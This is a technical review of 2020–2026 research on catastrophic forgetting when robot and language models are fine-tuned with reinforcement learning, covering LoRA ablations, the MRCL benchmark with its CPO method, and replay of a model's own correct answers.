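| Pi-0 model, RoboCasa kitchen tasks | 18.9 | 29.5 | 31.4 | −0.1 |
| OpenVLA model, ManiSkill tasks | 51.5 | 70.9 | 72.8 | −1.0 |
| Three other task orders | 56.9 | 79.8–81.2 | 85.8 | −0.3 to 1.6 |

The Pi-0 result is the weakest evidence here, because a model that succeeds less than a third of the time has less skill to forget. Pi-0 generates movements by gradually refining random noise, and Hu and colleagues found that models of this kind often needed tighter constraints, such as a lower LoRA rank.

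The longest run had 30 tasks, drawn from all three LIBERO sets. The team reports that the model retained its skills well, but shows the result only in a chart, without an average success rate or forgetting score. The run is encouraging but hard to compare with the five-task results.

Hu and colleagues report that these experiments took a total of about 3,600 days of computation on a single A100 chip. They say they looked for consistent trends across benchmarks rather than statistical significance in each one.

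### Removing one part at a time

To find out why the models forgot so little, the team removed on-policy learning, LoRA and the large model in turn on libero-spatial. In the supervised version, the model learned from 432 demonstrations. The small network had 12 million weights and started at a slightly higher level after training on 30 demonstrations. As in the comparison of PPO and SAC, the third column below is the final success rate plus forgetting.

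| Version | At start | Right after training | At the end | Forgetting | Zero-shot success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 56.9 | 81.4 | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.9 | 92.9 | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| No LoRA | 56.9 | 40.0 | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |
| Small network | 66.8 | 22.2 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced ordinary catastrophic forgetting. The model learned each task better than it did with reinforcement learning, but then forgot it. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar figure, 76.8 points, for supervised fine-tuning on ten LIBERO tasks in sequence.

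The other two versions failed differently. On average, both performed worse on a task right after training on it than before the sequence began. Forward transfer was −50.4 points without LoRA and −63.4 for the small network, so both had lost nearly all their initial skill at the later tasks before training on them. The small network's forgetting score was low (11.4) only because it had so little skill left to lose.

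The test without LoRA also may not isolate the effect of removing LoRA, because Hu and colleagues kept the same learning rate, and full fine-tuning usually needs a lower one than LoRA does. A model that gets worse at the task it is practicing has probably been trained with too high a learning rate. Repeating the run at several lower rates would show how much of the damage came from removing LoRA and how much from the learning rate.

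### On-policy data and model size

Hu and colleagues explain the benefit of on-policy data with the argument in *RL's Razor* that training on such data keeps a model close to where it started. The supervised run supports this argument, but they do not report how far the robot policies moved, so this part of the explanation is still a conjecture for robots.

Their explanation for the benefit of a large model starts from geometry. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so an update for a new task should rarely push along a direction that matters for old ones. This can't be the whole reason, because if gradients were random, the small network should have been safe too. The typical cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is about 1/√d, which is already down to 0.0003 for a network with 12 million weights.

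The team also measured the overlap directly, with a quantity they call Fisher energy:

E = Σ fᵢgᵢ² / Σ gᵢ², summed over all weights i.

Here gᵢ is the new task's gradient for weight i, and fᵢ is the weight's importance for the earlier training, taken from the same Fisher information that EWC uses and scaled so that the largest importance is 1. If one weight has importance 1 and another has importance 0, a gradient of (1, 3) gives E = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, because most of the update falls on the unimportant weight. The average E was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one.

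This fits the explanation, but it compares only two networks. The scale also depends on the most important weight in each network. If that weight were twice as important but the new task barely changed it, E would fall by almost half even though the new task did just as much damage. Like EWC, the measure ignores interactions between weights.

### Pretraining

The small network differed from the large one in design and pretraining as well as size. To separate the effect of pretraining from that of size, Liu, Kim and colleagues trained the same Pi-0 architecture from three starting points (*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, 2026). The models learned by imitating demonstrations, including some replayed from earlier tasks. With 1,000 stored steps per task, none of the three versions forgot much, but average success was 65.5%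 from scratch, 89.9% after pretraining on images and text, and 86.3% after further pretraining on robot data. With less replay, the pretrained versions also forgot less than the one trained from scratch.

Without replay, however, pretraining didn't prevent forgetting. On ten grocery tasks, Pi-0 lost about 70 points and GR00T N1.5, another large model, lost about 75. EWC barely helped. But much of this loss was easy to reverse. When Liu and colleagues retrained Pi-0 on an old task, it returned to its best score in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while a small network without pretraining needed between 33% and 187%. This fast relearning resembles the "savings" that psychologists measured in early networks.

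### Why LoRA helps

To test whether LoRA protects old skills because its updates have low rank, Hu and colleagues raised the rank from 32 to 512. They then estimated the number of independent directions in each layer's weight changes (the effective rank) and added up the size of the changes across those directions (the nuclear norm).

| Training | Mean effective rank | Spread between layers | Nuclear norm | Forgetting |
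| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 27.5 | 5.7 | 0.48 | 0.3 |
| LoRA, rank 512 | 303.4 | 89.3 | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 324.7 | 465.0 | 4.31 | 40.9 |

Rank-512 LoRA used nearly as many directions as full fine-tuning but forgot almost nothing, so low rank doesn't seem to be what prevents forgetting. The authors point to how the changes were distributed across layers, and conjecture that full fine-tuning heavily overwrites a few layers while LoRA prevents this. But the changes under full fine-tuning were also about ten times as large in total, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of their unevenness from the effect of their size. A lower learning rate might have reduced both.

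*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that LoRA preserves a robot model's abilities better than full fine-tuning.

Hu and colleagues argue that LoRA shouldn't slow reinforcement learning with a success-or-failure reward, even though it trains few weights, because the reward provides so little information. Each episode provides about one bit, so the whole sequence provides around 50,000 bits, while the LoRA matrices hold about 100 million weights. A demonstration contains far more information because it specifies an action at every step. The argument is theoretical, though the high success rates are consistent with it.

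### Results from other groups

In *ACCRUE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the method of Hu and colleagues on two simulated assembly benchmarks, with tasks such as threading nuts and inserting plugs. It again forgot very little, with final losses of 6.1 and 1.9 points. But its final success rates were 59.4% and 73.0%, below the 68.7% and 75.7% that the base policy reached without reinforcement learning.

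The training budget may explain much of this. Kim and colleagues allowed 500,000 steps per task, whereas 10,240 episodes of up to 512 steps add up to as many as 5.2 million. Their own method, which reuses old data, ended at 91.7% and 86.3%. They also point out that Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on the whole set of tasks before the sequence began. The robot was therefore improving at tasks it had already been trained on, which is probably easier than learning unfamiliar ones.

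*Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which robot policies learned eight tasks in sequence with LoRA and forgot much of what they had learned. In one, a policy trained with PPO, an on-policy method, fell from 63.7% average success to 11.7%. This policy had no large-scale pretraining, and it practiced inside a learned world model instead of the usual simulator. In the other, Pi-0 learned with an off-policy method and forgot 61.4 points.

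The first experiment lacks a large pretrained model and the second lacks on-policy learning, so neither repeats the original study. Both results are consistent with the claim that a robot needs all three parts. They also show that LoRA by itself offers little protection against forgetting.

### Related tasks and fixed goals

Hu and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation. Kim and colleagues tested their method on a real robot arm, where it still succeeded at earlier tasks in at least 18 of 20 trials. However, that method replays old experience.

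The tasks are also closely related. Every libero-spatial task ends with a black bowl on a plate, so practicing one may help maintain the others. The team chose tasks at which the starting model had some success but room to improve. A harder test would alternate between tasks that require opposite movements. The RoboCasa experiment trained the robot to turn on a faucet but only tested it on turning one off.

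The success test for each instruction never changes either, so the experiments don't show what would happen if "deliver the parcel" came to mean a different door. Naming the new door in the instruction would remove the ambiguity, but the robot may not be able to follow a new instruction. After training on five grocery items, the model put those items in the basket in 93.2% of attempts but succeeded in only 25.4% of attempts with five other items, although the instructions differed only in the item's name.

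## Newer reasoning tasks on which reinforcement learning does forget

Hu and colleagues trained robots on closely related tasks that the robots could partly do from the start. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that many tests of language models have been too easy in a similar way. They trained models on five newer, more varied tasks in turn. With reinforcement learning, the models forgot a substantial part of what they had learned, though less than with supervised fine-tuning.

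### How familiar tasks can hide forgetting

Luo and colleagues mainly criticize the study by Lai and colleagues. That study used seven sets of questions released between 2018 and 2023, but the model it trained, Qwen2.5-VL, came out in 2025, so the model's original training may have included many of these questions or similar ones. Luo and colleagues also object to conclusions drawn from a narrow range of tasks, such as those in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2026), which relies on a single jigsaw task.

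A model's familiarity with a task affects its forgetting score because the score is measured from the accuracy the model reaches right after training on that task. If training raised accuracy from 93% to 95% and later training erased that gain, accuracy would fall by only 2 points. A model that had improved from 20% to 85% could lose 65 points in the same way.

### Five recent tasks

The new benchmark, MRCL (Multimodal Reasoning Continual Learning), consists of five sets of questions about images. The models learn the sets in the order below. The last column gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, when it reasons step by step, before it is trained on any of the sets.

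| Task | What the model has to do | Training questions | Accuracy before training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedBookVQA | Recognize symptoms and surgical procedures | 1,400 | 48.7% |
| Navigation | Find the shortest path through a grid with holes | 1,500 | 20.8% |
| We-Math2.0 | Solve math problems with figures | 5,700 | 39.1% |
| Puzzle | Put the pieces of a picture in order | 6,000 | 24.8% |
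| FinMME | Read financial charts | 8,000 | 39.0% |

The datasets came out between May and October 2025, which lowers the risk that the models had already seen them but doesn't rule it out. Qwen3-VL's technical report came later, in November 2025, and MedBookVQA draws on open-access books that may be much older. The low starting scores are better evidence that the models had a lot to learn.

### What the models lost

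The table gives mean accuracy over all five tasks, measured right after training on each task and again at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that limits the change in probability of a whole answer instead of each token. CPO, the paper's own method, adds a penalty to GSPO.

| Method | 4B model | 2B model | 8B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.77 → 40.30 | 57.53 → 35.33 | 62.59 → 42.59 |
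| GRPO | 59.34 → 48.46 | 55.90 → 44.29 | 66.06 → 56.56 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.67 → 52.15 | 48.82 → 42.32 | – |
| GSPO | 70.07 → 55.93 | 64.70 → 49.89 | 69.36 → 55.56 |
| CPO | 69.73 → 67.32 | 65.34 → 53.82 | 69.23 → 67.48 |

These averages include the last task, which no later training could damage. Over the first four tasks alone, the 4B model lost an average of 28.1 points with supervised fine-tuning, 17.7 with GSPO and 13.6 with GRPO. In the study by Lai and colleagues, the loss with GRPO was only 2.3 points.

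The comparison with supervised fine-tuning doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data. Luo and colleagues chose to train the supervised models without worked solutions, so those models learned to give the answer directly, while the models trained with reinforcement learning reasoned first. Some of the difference in forgetting could come from the reasoning.

More than half of the forgetting under both GRPO and GSPO came from Navigation. The 4B model's accuracy on that task changed like this:

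| After training on | Supervised | GRPO | GSPO | CPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation | 72.8 | 46.1 | 85.9 | 83.6 |
| We-Math2.0 | 52.8 | 11.0 | 59.6 | 72.2 |
| Puzzle | 14.9 | 11.0 | 39.9 | 70.6 |
| FinMME | 5.7 | 15.3 | 43.2 | 73.7 |

With GRPO, the model ended below the 20.8% it had scored before any training. But the scoring probably makes the loss of skill look larger than it is, because a path counts only if every move is correct, and some test paths have 15 moves. A model that gets each move right 98% of the time, independently of the others, solves 82% of ten-move mazes, while one that gets each move right 90% of the time solves only 35%.

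In one of the paper's examples, a three-by-three maze, the GSPO model found the correct path right after Navigation training. After the last task, it still listed the positions of both holes correctly, but the second move of its path led into one of them.

The training method may also have contributed. Luo and colleagues updated all the weights, whereas the robots that forgot little were trained with LoRA. Training the same models with the same settings on the older question sets would show how much of the forgetting comes from the new tasks.

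### Measuring KL on the earlier tasks

GRPO's optional KL penalty measures divergence on questions from the current task. Luo and colleagues argue that this is the wrong place to measure it, because forgetting depends on how behavior changes on the earlier tasks. As in the junction example, a policy can change little on the new task and a lot on an old one.

They support this with a bound on how far the average reward on an earlier task, η, can change:

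|η(old) − η(present)| ≤ B √(HD/2).

B is the largest possible difference in reward between two answers to the same question, and H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer. D is KL(old‖present) per token, averaged over the earlier task's questions and the old policy's answers to them.

The proof has three main steps:

1. The average reward can change by at most B times the total variation between the two policies' distributions over whole answers.
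2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the total variation to √(KL/2).
3. The KL divergence for whole answers is the sum of the divergences for their tokens, which is HD.

The bound assumes that rewards and answer lengths are limited and that the earlier task keeps the same questions and reward function. If the correct answers change, staying close to the old policy does not guarantee any level of performance under the new ones.

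The bound is also loose. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and the divergence between the policies is 0.01 at each token of a 200-token answer. The total divergence is then 2, so the bound allows the reward to change by 1, the largest change possible. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 would require a total divergence of at most 0.02. Divergence on a new task may still predict forgetting in practice.

### Whether the usual KL penalty helps

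Luo and colleagues' tables only partly support their conclusion that the current-task penalty limits learning without reliably improving retention. The 4B and 2B models both forgot less with the penalty. The drop in mean accuracy shrank from 10.9 to 6.5 points for the 4B model and from 11.6 to 6.5 for the 2B model. The 4B model also ended higher, at 52.15% instead of 48.46%, but the 2B model learned much less and ended lower, at 42.32% instead of 44.29%. Luo and colleagues did not run the 8B model with the penalty.

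Navigation accounts for almost all of the difference in the penalty's effect between the two model sizes. On that task, the penalty raised the 4B model's final accuracy by 17.5 points and lowered the 2B model's by 12.7. On the other four tasks, the models with the penalty ended 0.3 and 0.7 points higher on average, which is too little to mean much. The paper tested only one penalty strength. Its results are compatible with a penalty that reduces forgetting but sometimes limits learning too much.

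The paper also misdescribes *RL's Razor* as partly crediting the KL penalty for reduced forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained without one and credited on-policy sampling. They used KL divergence on the new task to predict forgetting after training. They do recommend that future methods keep this divergence small, and they mention earlier reports that a penalty helps. The MRCL results don't refute their law. Luo and colleagues report divergence on the earlier tasks, where CPO's was much lower than GSPO's, and the smaller drops with the penalty are what one would expect from the law.

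### Protecting the weights that moved most

CPO (Continual Policy Optimization) tries to limit divergence on earlier tasks without storing any of their data:

1. The model learns the first task with ordinary GSPO.
2. CPO measures how far each weight moved during that task, |after − before|.
3. Within each weight matrix or other block of weights, it adds those that moved most to a protected set. It takes the top 2.5% in the 4B and 8B models and the top 10% in the 2B model.
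4. During the next task, it adds a penalty to the GSPO loss, equal to λ times the average distance of the protected weights from their values at the end of the previous task. The paper uses λ = 100.
5. After that task, it adds the weights that moved most this time and repeats the process.

Like Elastic Weight Consolidation, CPO protects weights that seem important for old tasks. EWC estimates importance from the Fisher information, which takes extra gradient calculations. CPO uses movement instead, and the paper derives a relation between the two:

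expected squared movement of weight k = η² σ² Cₖ Fₖ.

Here η is the learning rate, σ² is the average squared advantage, and Fₖ is the weight's Fisher information. Cₖ depends on how consistently the weight's gradients point in one direction and how noisy they are. If Cₖ is similar for all weights, ranking them by movement or by Fisher information gives the same order.

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, an optimizer that scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients. Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another has a steady gradient of 0.01. Plain gradient descent moves the first 100 times as far, while AdamW moves both about equally. Movement in these experiments may therefore say more about how consistent a weight's gradients were than about its Fisher information. The case for ranking by movement rests mainly on the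 results with the 4B model:

| Method | Right after training | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSPO, no protection | 70.07 | 55.93 |
| CPO with randomly chosen weights | 69.22 | 56.15 |
| CPO with a squared penalty | 69.68 | 57.36 |
| CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 |

Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights achieved almost nothing, so the choice of weights matters. The form of the penalty matters as much. CPO's penalty pulls equally hard on a weight however little it has moved, while a squared penalty pulls less on weights that have moved less. With the squared penalty, many protected weights moved a little, and Luo and colleagues think these small changes added up. They checked that the squared penalty was active but report only one strength for it, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

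CPO worked less well on the smallest model. The 2B model's mean accuracy fell by 11.5 points, about the same as with GRPO, although CPO protected a larger share of its weights. The model trained with CPO still ended with the highest accuracy because it had learned more. The paper doesn't compare CPO with EWC or replay on MRCL, so it doesn't show whether ranking by movement works better than the older methods.

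CPO also never removes a weight from the protected set. If the rules of Navigation changed so that the player could cross holes, CPO would still resist changes to the weights involved in avoiding holes.

Luo and colleagues also tested the models on 11 benchmarks outside MRCL. After the whole sequence, the 4B model averaged 50.9% with GSPO and 64.3% with CPO, compared with 59.5% before training. They suggest that skills learned from each task survived later training and so helped on these benchmarks. Although the CPO model's average rose, its score on RealworldQA, which tests understanding of everyday scenes, fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

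### Tests by other groups

*Taming the Implicit* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that forgetting under reinforcement learning rises sharply across several algorithms when the tasks differ greatly.

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, used the code that Luo and colleagues released to train three sizes of Qwen3-VL on three MRCL tasks, one task at a time. They tested each trained model on ten outside benchmarks. In the worst case, training the 2B model on MedBookVQA with GRPO cut its score on CountBenchQA, an object-counting test, by 67% of its original value. Other scores often rose in the same runs. Of the 68 runs that learned their task well enough to compare, 20 lost less than 5% on average but more than 20% on their worst benchmark.

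Choosing the worst of ten noisy scores makes any method look bad, but noise can't explain a loss of 67%. (The same run scored 99.8% on MedBookVQA itself, while Luo and colleagues report 63.8% for GRPO at this size. The two teams may have trained or scored the models differently.)

CPO did poorly in several of these tests. The 8B model lost 64.7% on its worst benchmark after MedBookVQA and 44.6% after Puzzle, and both losses were larger than with plain GRPO. But CPO needs an earlier task to identify the weights to protect. Kumar and colleagues treated three segments of each run as separate tasks, so CPO protected the weights that had changed most for the new task, which may not be the ones the model's older skills depend on. The tests cast doubt on CPO as a general safeguard, but they don't contradict its results on a sequence of tasks.

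The current-task KL penalty was the best of the existing methods on the 8B model, with worst losses between 7.6% and 14.2%, but it wasn't reliable on other models. The 2B model lost 36.0% on one benchmark after training on MedBookVQA, and Gemma 4 E2B lost 52.7%.

Kumar and colleagues also found much less forgetting in four text-only models. This may explain part of the disagreement with *RL's Razor*, whose language models were also text-only. It can't explain the low forgetting that Lai and colleagues found, because their model used images.

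A small experiment suggests that forgetting also depends on how familiar the model already is with the new task. *RL's Razor* used a network that learned about both clothes and digits before training further on digits. Kumar and colleagues first trained a similar network on clothes alone, so it could only guess whether a digit was odd or even. GRPO then taught it to tell odd digits from even ones almost perfectly, but its accuracy on clothes fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. The two experiments also differ in other settings, but the result fits the two-bump simulation, in which reinforcement learning forgot more when the model started further from the new task.

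Their own method, Content-Free Anchoring (CFA), records what the original model predicts at each position in 1,280 sequences of random tokens, then penalizes changes in those predictions during training. It measures change by comparing the average of the numerical vectors that represent the predicted tokens, rather than by KL, so swapping one word for a similar one adds little to the penalty. CFA kept the worst loss below 10% in all nine combinations of task and model size, so it is unclear which inputs divergence needs to be measured on.

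In a test on Navigation with the 2B model, random sequences worked about as well as a selection of real images and questions once there were 640 of them. The bound applies only to divergence on the earlier tasks, but a penalty measured on meaningless text still preserved most of the model's skills. Kumar and colleagues expect this to work less well for skills close to the new task, which need real examples according to their theory. They tested CFA on only one task at a time, so their results don't show whether random text can protect skills through a whole sequence.

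## Replaying a language model's own earlier answers

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the models forgot old tasks while training on new ones. A model can also forget while training on a single, fixed set of questions. Shen, Milani and colleagues call this endogenous forgetting (*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, 2026), because the model itself causes the change in its training data. They reduced it by replaying the model's own correct answers.

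### How a fixed set of questions turns into changing data

GRPO learns nothing from a question when all the answers in a group get the same score. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p and writes eight answers, the chance that the group contains both right and wrong ones is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is 99% at p = 0.5 but only 8% at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. Training therefore concentrates on questions that the model sometimes gets right, and these change as it learns. The answers it trains on also change, because the model writes them itself.

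Once the model has mastered a question, it gets little further practice on it, and updates for other questions can weaken the skill. If the model starts making mistakes, the question provides a training signal again and the model can relearn it, so its success rate may go up and down. But if the success rate falls to 0.001, fewer than 1% of groups contain a correct answer, and the model may never recover the skill.

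Average accuracy can hide such losses. Shen and colleagues therefore compare each question's success rate with the best rate it has reached at any checkpoint so far:

- attained gain is the best rate minus the initial rate, averaged over the questions;
- unrecovered loss is the best rate minus the current rate, averaged over the questions.

The change in average accuracy is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. Suppose a model trains on three questions:

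| Question | Start | Halfway | End | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The average rises throughout, although the model has lost most of its ability to answer A.

The highest of several noisy measurements is usually above the true value, so even a model that never changed would appear to have forgotten something. To counter this, Shen and colleagues pick the best checkpoint using half of the sampled answers and measure its success rate on the other half.

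### The same answers in a different order

To test whether the changing data cause forgetting, Shen and colleagues saved the correct answers from GRPO runs, leaving out groups in which every answer was correct. They then trained two fresh copies of the base model on these answers with one pass of supervised fine-tuning. One copy saw the answers in the order the GRPO run had produced them, and the other in random order.

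They did this for six combinations of model and subject. Each cell gives the result for the original order, then for the shuffled order. The last column is the share of questions that the model answers correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

| Subject and model | Unrecovered loss | Success in one attempt (%) | Success within 64 attempts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 / 7.2 | 51.0 / 47.9 | 79.6 / 79.2 |
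| Math, Qwen2.5-3B | 7.9 / 3.6 | 23.2 / 26.0 | 51.9 / 59.4 |
| Math, Llama 3.2 3B | 7.3 / 4.4 | 21.5 / 22.2 | 46.8 / 52.1 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 4.7 / 2.9 | 66.1 / 64.8 | 84.7 / 85.1 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | 12.4 / 4.3 | 53.2 / 57.0 | 71.2 / 77.6 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3 / 2.8 | 61.7 / 62.8 | 77.6 / 79.3 |

The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six cases. On math with Qwen2.5-3B, the loss was more than twice as large, and the rate of success within 64 attempts ended 7.5 points lower. That rate is sensitive to questions the model rarely gets right, so performance on those questions seems to have dropped most.

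The original order, however, produced a larger attained gain in every case. On the logic puzzles, where the model has to work out who is lying, the additional gain was 5.4 points and the additional loss only 2.3, so the original order gave the better single-attempt score. The base model had solved only 6.5% of these puzzles in one attempt, which left it a lot to learn. The original order also scored better on coding with Qwen2.5-3B, but by a smaller margin.

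GRPO skips questions the model has mastered, which could cause part of the forgetting. But when Shen and colleagues put the answers to those questions back into the data, the original order still caused more loss in all six cases, so the gradual change in the answers themselves probably also contributes.

### Replaying correct answers during reinforcement learning

Shuffling isn't possible during reinforcement learning, because the later answers don't exist yet. Shen and colleagues instead store each correct answer and add a term to GRPO's objective:

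λ × average of (1/|y|) ln π(y | x).

The average is over stored questions x and their correct answers y, |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and λ is 0.1. This is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own past correct answers. Like CLEAR's policy cloning, it penalizes the model for giving low probability to its earlier behavior, but it copies only behavior that earned the reward.

The method replays a question more often if the model has recently done badly on it. Each question's weight is (1 − p̃)c, where p̃ is the model's success rate on the question when GRPO last sampled it. The factor c drops to 0 after a replay and rises back to 1 over one pass through the training data. A question that the model last got right in two of eight attempts has a weight of 0.75 when c is 1, and 0.375 when c has risen halfway, to 0.5.

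The table compares GRPO without and with replay, after the same number of updates:

| Subject and model | Unrecovered loss | Success in one attempt (%) | Success within 64 attempts (%) | Base model within 64 attempts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7 / 2.4 | 93.4 / 96.6 | 98.0 / 100.0 | 76.4 |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.2 / 1.7 | 31.8 / 58.6 | 31.8 / 59.4 | 22.4 |
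| Math, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6 / 3.4 | 23.1 / 25.5 | 54.0 / 62.7 | 63.6 |
| Math, Llama 3.2 3B | 7.7 / 1.7 | 19.7 / 19.9 | 42.7 / 57.8 | 60.2 |
| Math, Qwen3-8B | 17.5 / 4.5 | 34.4 / 41.3 | 68.8 / 75.5 | 77.3 |
| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.9 / 4.1 | 63.0 / 65.2 | 70.3 / 83.7 | 84.8 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 6.3 / 3.2 | 66.7 / 67.0 | 80.0 / 83.5 | 85.8 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1 / 6.6 | 60.5 / 59.6 | 69.8 / 77.9 | 80.8 |

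Replay raised success within 64 attempts everywhere, often by a lot, but usually raised the single-attempt score by only a few points. On math and coding, however, even the models with replay scored slightly below the base model within 64 attempts. Replay kept the models from losing answers that the base model could already find, but it didn't add to those answers overall.

The biggest difference was in letter arithmetic, where the model has to work out which digit each letter stands for in a sum. Without replay, the model largely stopped improving within 150 steps, and the share of training questions that gave any signal fell to zero. It scored the same with one attempt as with 64, which means it solved about a third of the puzzles every time and never solved the others.

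The problem didn't show up in its unrecovered loss, which was only 0.2 points. If a puzzle's success rate falls from 0.02 to 0, the average hardly changes, but the model can no longer find a correct answer to learn from. Replay can help the model solve such a puzzle again if the buffer holds a correct answer to it.

Shen and colleagues also tried a penalty on KL(present‖base), which keeps the model close to the base model. On math, the penalty limited learning and still allowed more unrecovered loss than replay. It can protect abilities the base model already had, but not what the model learned later in the run. Replay also kept training stable at learning rates where GRPO collapsed without protection, and sometimes even with the KL penalty. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

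### Earlier signs in games and robots

Game-playing agents had shown similar forgetting years earlier. In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft*, Scheller, Schraner and Vogel (2020) trained agents to mine a diamond, which requires a long chain of tools and materials. The reward mostly doubles from one item to the next. The agents first imitated human players and then trained with reinforcement learning for 8 million frames.

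Practice made the agents better at the early steps and much worse at the later, more valuable ones. Their average score fell from 16.2 after imitation to 2.9. They rarely reached the later steps, so most updates concerned the early ones and overwrote what the agents had learned from people.

Ordinary replay and a separate network for the critic brought the score back to 15.7. Adding CLEAR's cloning losses raised it to 37.5. Another remedy, ignoring actions that turned out worse than expected, raised it to 27.1 without CLEAR and to 39.9 with it. With three runs per method, the difference between 37.5 and 39.9 is too small to trust. All the agents scored far below the human players, who averaged 1,004.

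In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) divide a task's states into CLOSE states, which the agent meets from the start, and FAR states, which it reaches only after doing well in the CLOSE ones. A pretrained agent may be good at the FAR states but lose that skill while it practices the CLOSE ones.

In one test, a simulated robot had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall in one episode. It could already do the last two steps. With ordinary fine-tuning, it forgot them while learning the first two and did no better than a robot trained from scratch. When it also rehearsed its old behavior on stored states, it completed all four steps in 80% of episodes.

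The agents playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge had practiced only from Room 7 onward. During fine-tuning from the first room, they got worse at Room 7 until they began to reach it, after about 20 million steps. They never fully regained their earlier skill there.

Which states the agent rehearses matters a great deal. Wołczyk and colleagues compared two penalties based on KL(pretrained‖present), one measured on stored states from pretraining and the other on states the agent is currently visiting. Only the penalty on stored states worked for the robot and in Montezuma's Revenge. The other made the agent copy its pretrained behavior in the CLOSE states, where it had never learned what to do.

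In the dungeon game NetHack, the penalty on current states did best. The pretrained agent had imitated a strong program and already behaved sensibly on the first level, so copying its pretrained behavior there did no harm. Its score rose from about 5,000 points to over 10,000, while ordinary fine-tuning made the agent worse. But this penalty had trouble preserving the agent's skill at a box-pushing puzzle deeper in the dungeon, which the agent didn't reach early in training.

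Solving that puzzle unlocks equipment needed later but brings no immediate reward, so an agent that learns from short-term rewards has an incentive to stop solving it. Wołczyk and colleagues note that someone still has to work out which behaviors an agent should forget. They also warn that rehearsal can stop an agent from improving if its old policy was poor.

### On-Policy Replay in a sequence of tasks

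Replaying a model's own answers can also help when tasks come one after another. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a different team from the one behind *Retaining by Doing*, start from the usual supervised method. Ordinary replay mixes some old questions and their original example answers into the new training data. On-Policy Replay keeps the old questions but replaces the answers with the model's own:

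1. After each task, the model writes one answer to each available question from the earlier tasks.
2. A scoring rule rates the answers, using the measure by which each task judges success.
3. The method keeps the best answers, with an equal number for each earlier task.
4. The model trains on these together with the next task's examples, using ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

The replay budget is the number of stored answers as a percentage of the number of new examples. Each task here has 5,000 examples, so a budget of 1% means 50 stored answers, or about seven for each earlier task when the model reaches the eighth task.

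The eight tasks include summarizing meetings, completing computer code, answering science questions and simplifying German news. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Method | Replay budget | Final accuracy (%) | Backward transfer (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No replay | – | 55.02 | −13.93 |
| Ordinary replay | 1% | 62.57 | −4.27 |
| On-Policy Replay | 1% | 65.45 | −2.29 |
| Ordinary replay | 10% | 66.08 | −1.37 |
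| On-Policy Replay | 10% | 65.92 | −0.65 |

Most of the improvement came from replaying anything. Replaying the model's own answers roughly halved the forgetting that remained. At a budget of 10%, ordinary replay had slightly higher final accuracy, so the model's own answers seem most useful when very few can be stored.

The accuracy figures call for caution because the paper's reported average for ordinary replay at 1% doesn't match the task scores it lists. Those eight scores average 65.5%, not 62.6%, and the scores for On-Policy Replay average 66.1%. This reduces On-Policy Replay's lead from 2.9 points to 0.6. The same check on Llama 3.1 8B reduces the lead from 3.6 points to 0.9.

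With one version of the method, a third model, Qwen3-8B, scores exactly 2.58 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on each of the eight tasks. Separate measurements of two models are very unlikely to differ by the same amount on every task, so the Qwen3-8B results add little support for the method.

### Why low-scoring answers did harm

In a test by Chen and colleagues, the benefit of replaying a model's own answers depended on which answers were kept. With a replay budget of 10%, keeping the lowest-scoring answers instead of the best lowered backward transfer from −0.65 to −3.47, which is worse than the −1.37 of ordinary replay.

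Training a model on a representative sample of its own answers does not change it at first. For example, if the model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and the replayed answers have the same proportions, its current probabilities already give the lowest possible loss on those answers. Once training on the new task shifts these probabilities, replay moves them back toward their earlier values.

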